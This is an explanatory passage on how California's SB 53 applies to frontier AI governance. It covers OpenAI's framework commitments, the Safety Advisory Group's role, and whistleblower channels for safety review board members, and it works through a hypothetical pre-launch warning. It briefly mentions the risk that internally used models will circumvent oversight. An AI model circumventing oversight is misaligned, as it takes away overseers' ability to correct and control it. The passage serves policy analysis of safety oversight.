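OpenAI's promises under this law are limited. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models it has released and, in some cases, the risk that internally used models will circumvent oversight. Not For Private Gain notes that the document leaves out the part of the *Preparedness Framework* that makes the SAG responsible for judging threat models, capability thresholds and safeguards. If leadership ignored that role, it might not break any promise that California can enforce.

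SB 53 does more for individual board members through its whistleblower protections. These cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most members of a safety review board. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate.

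An embedded assessor is not on that list, so the security member would be safer writing to the attorney general than talking to METR. The member would also need reasonable grounds to believe the danger was serious enough. A borderline result on a hacking test and a weak safeguard might not qualify, even if they justified a three-week retest.

Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously and must send them monthly updates on any investigation. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the security member used this channel on the first day of the example, the company could comply with the law and still launch the model weeks before the directors read the warning.
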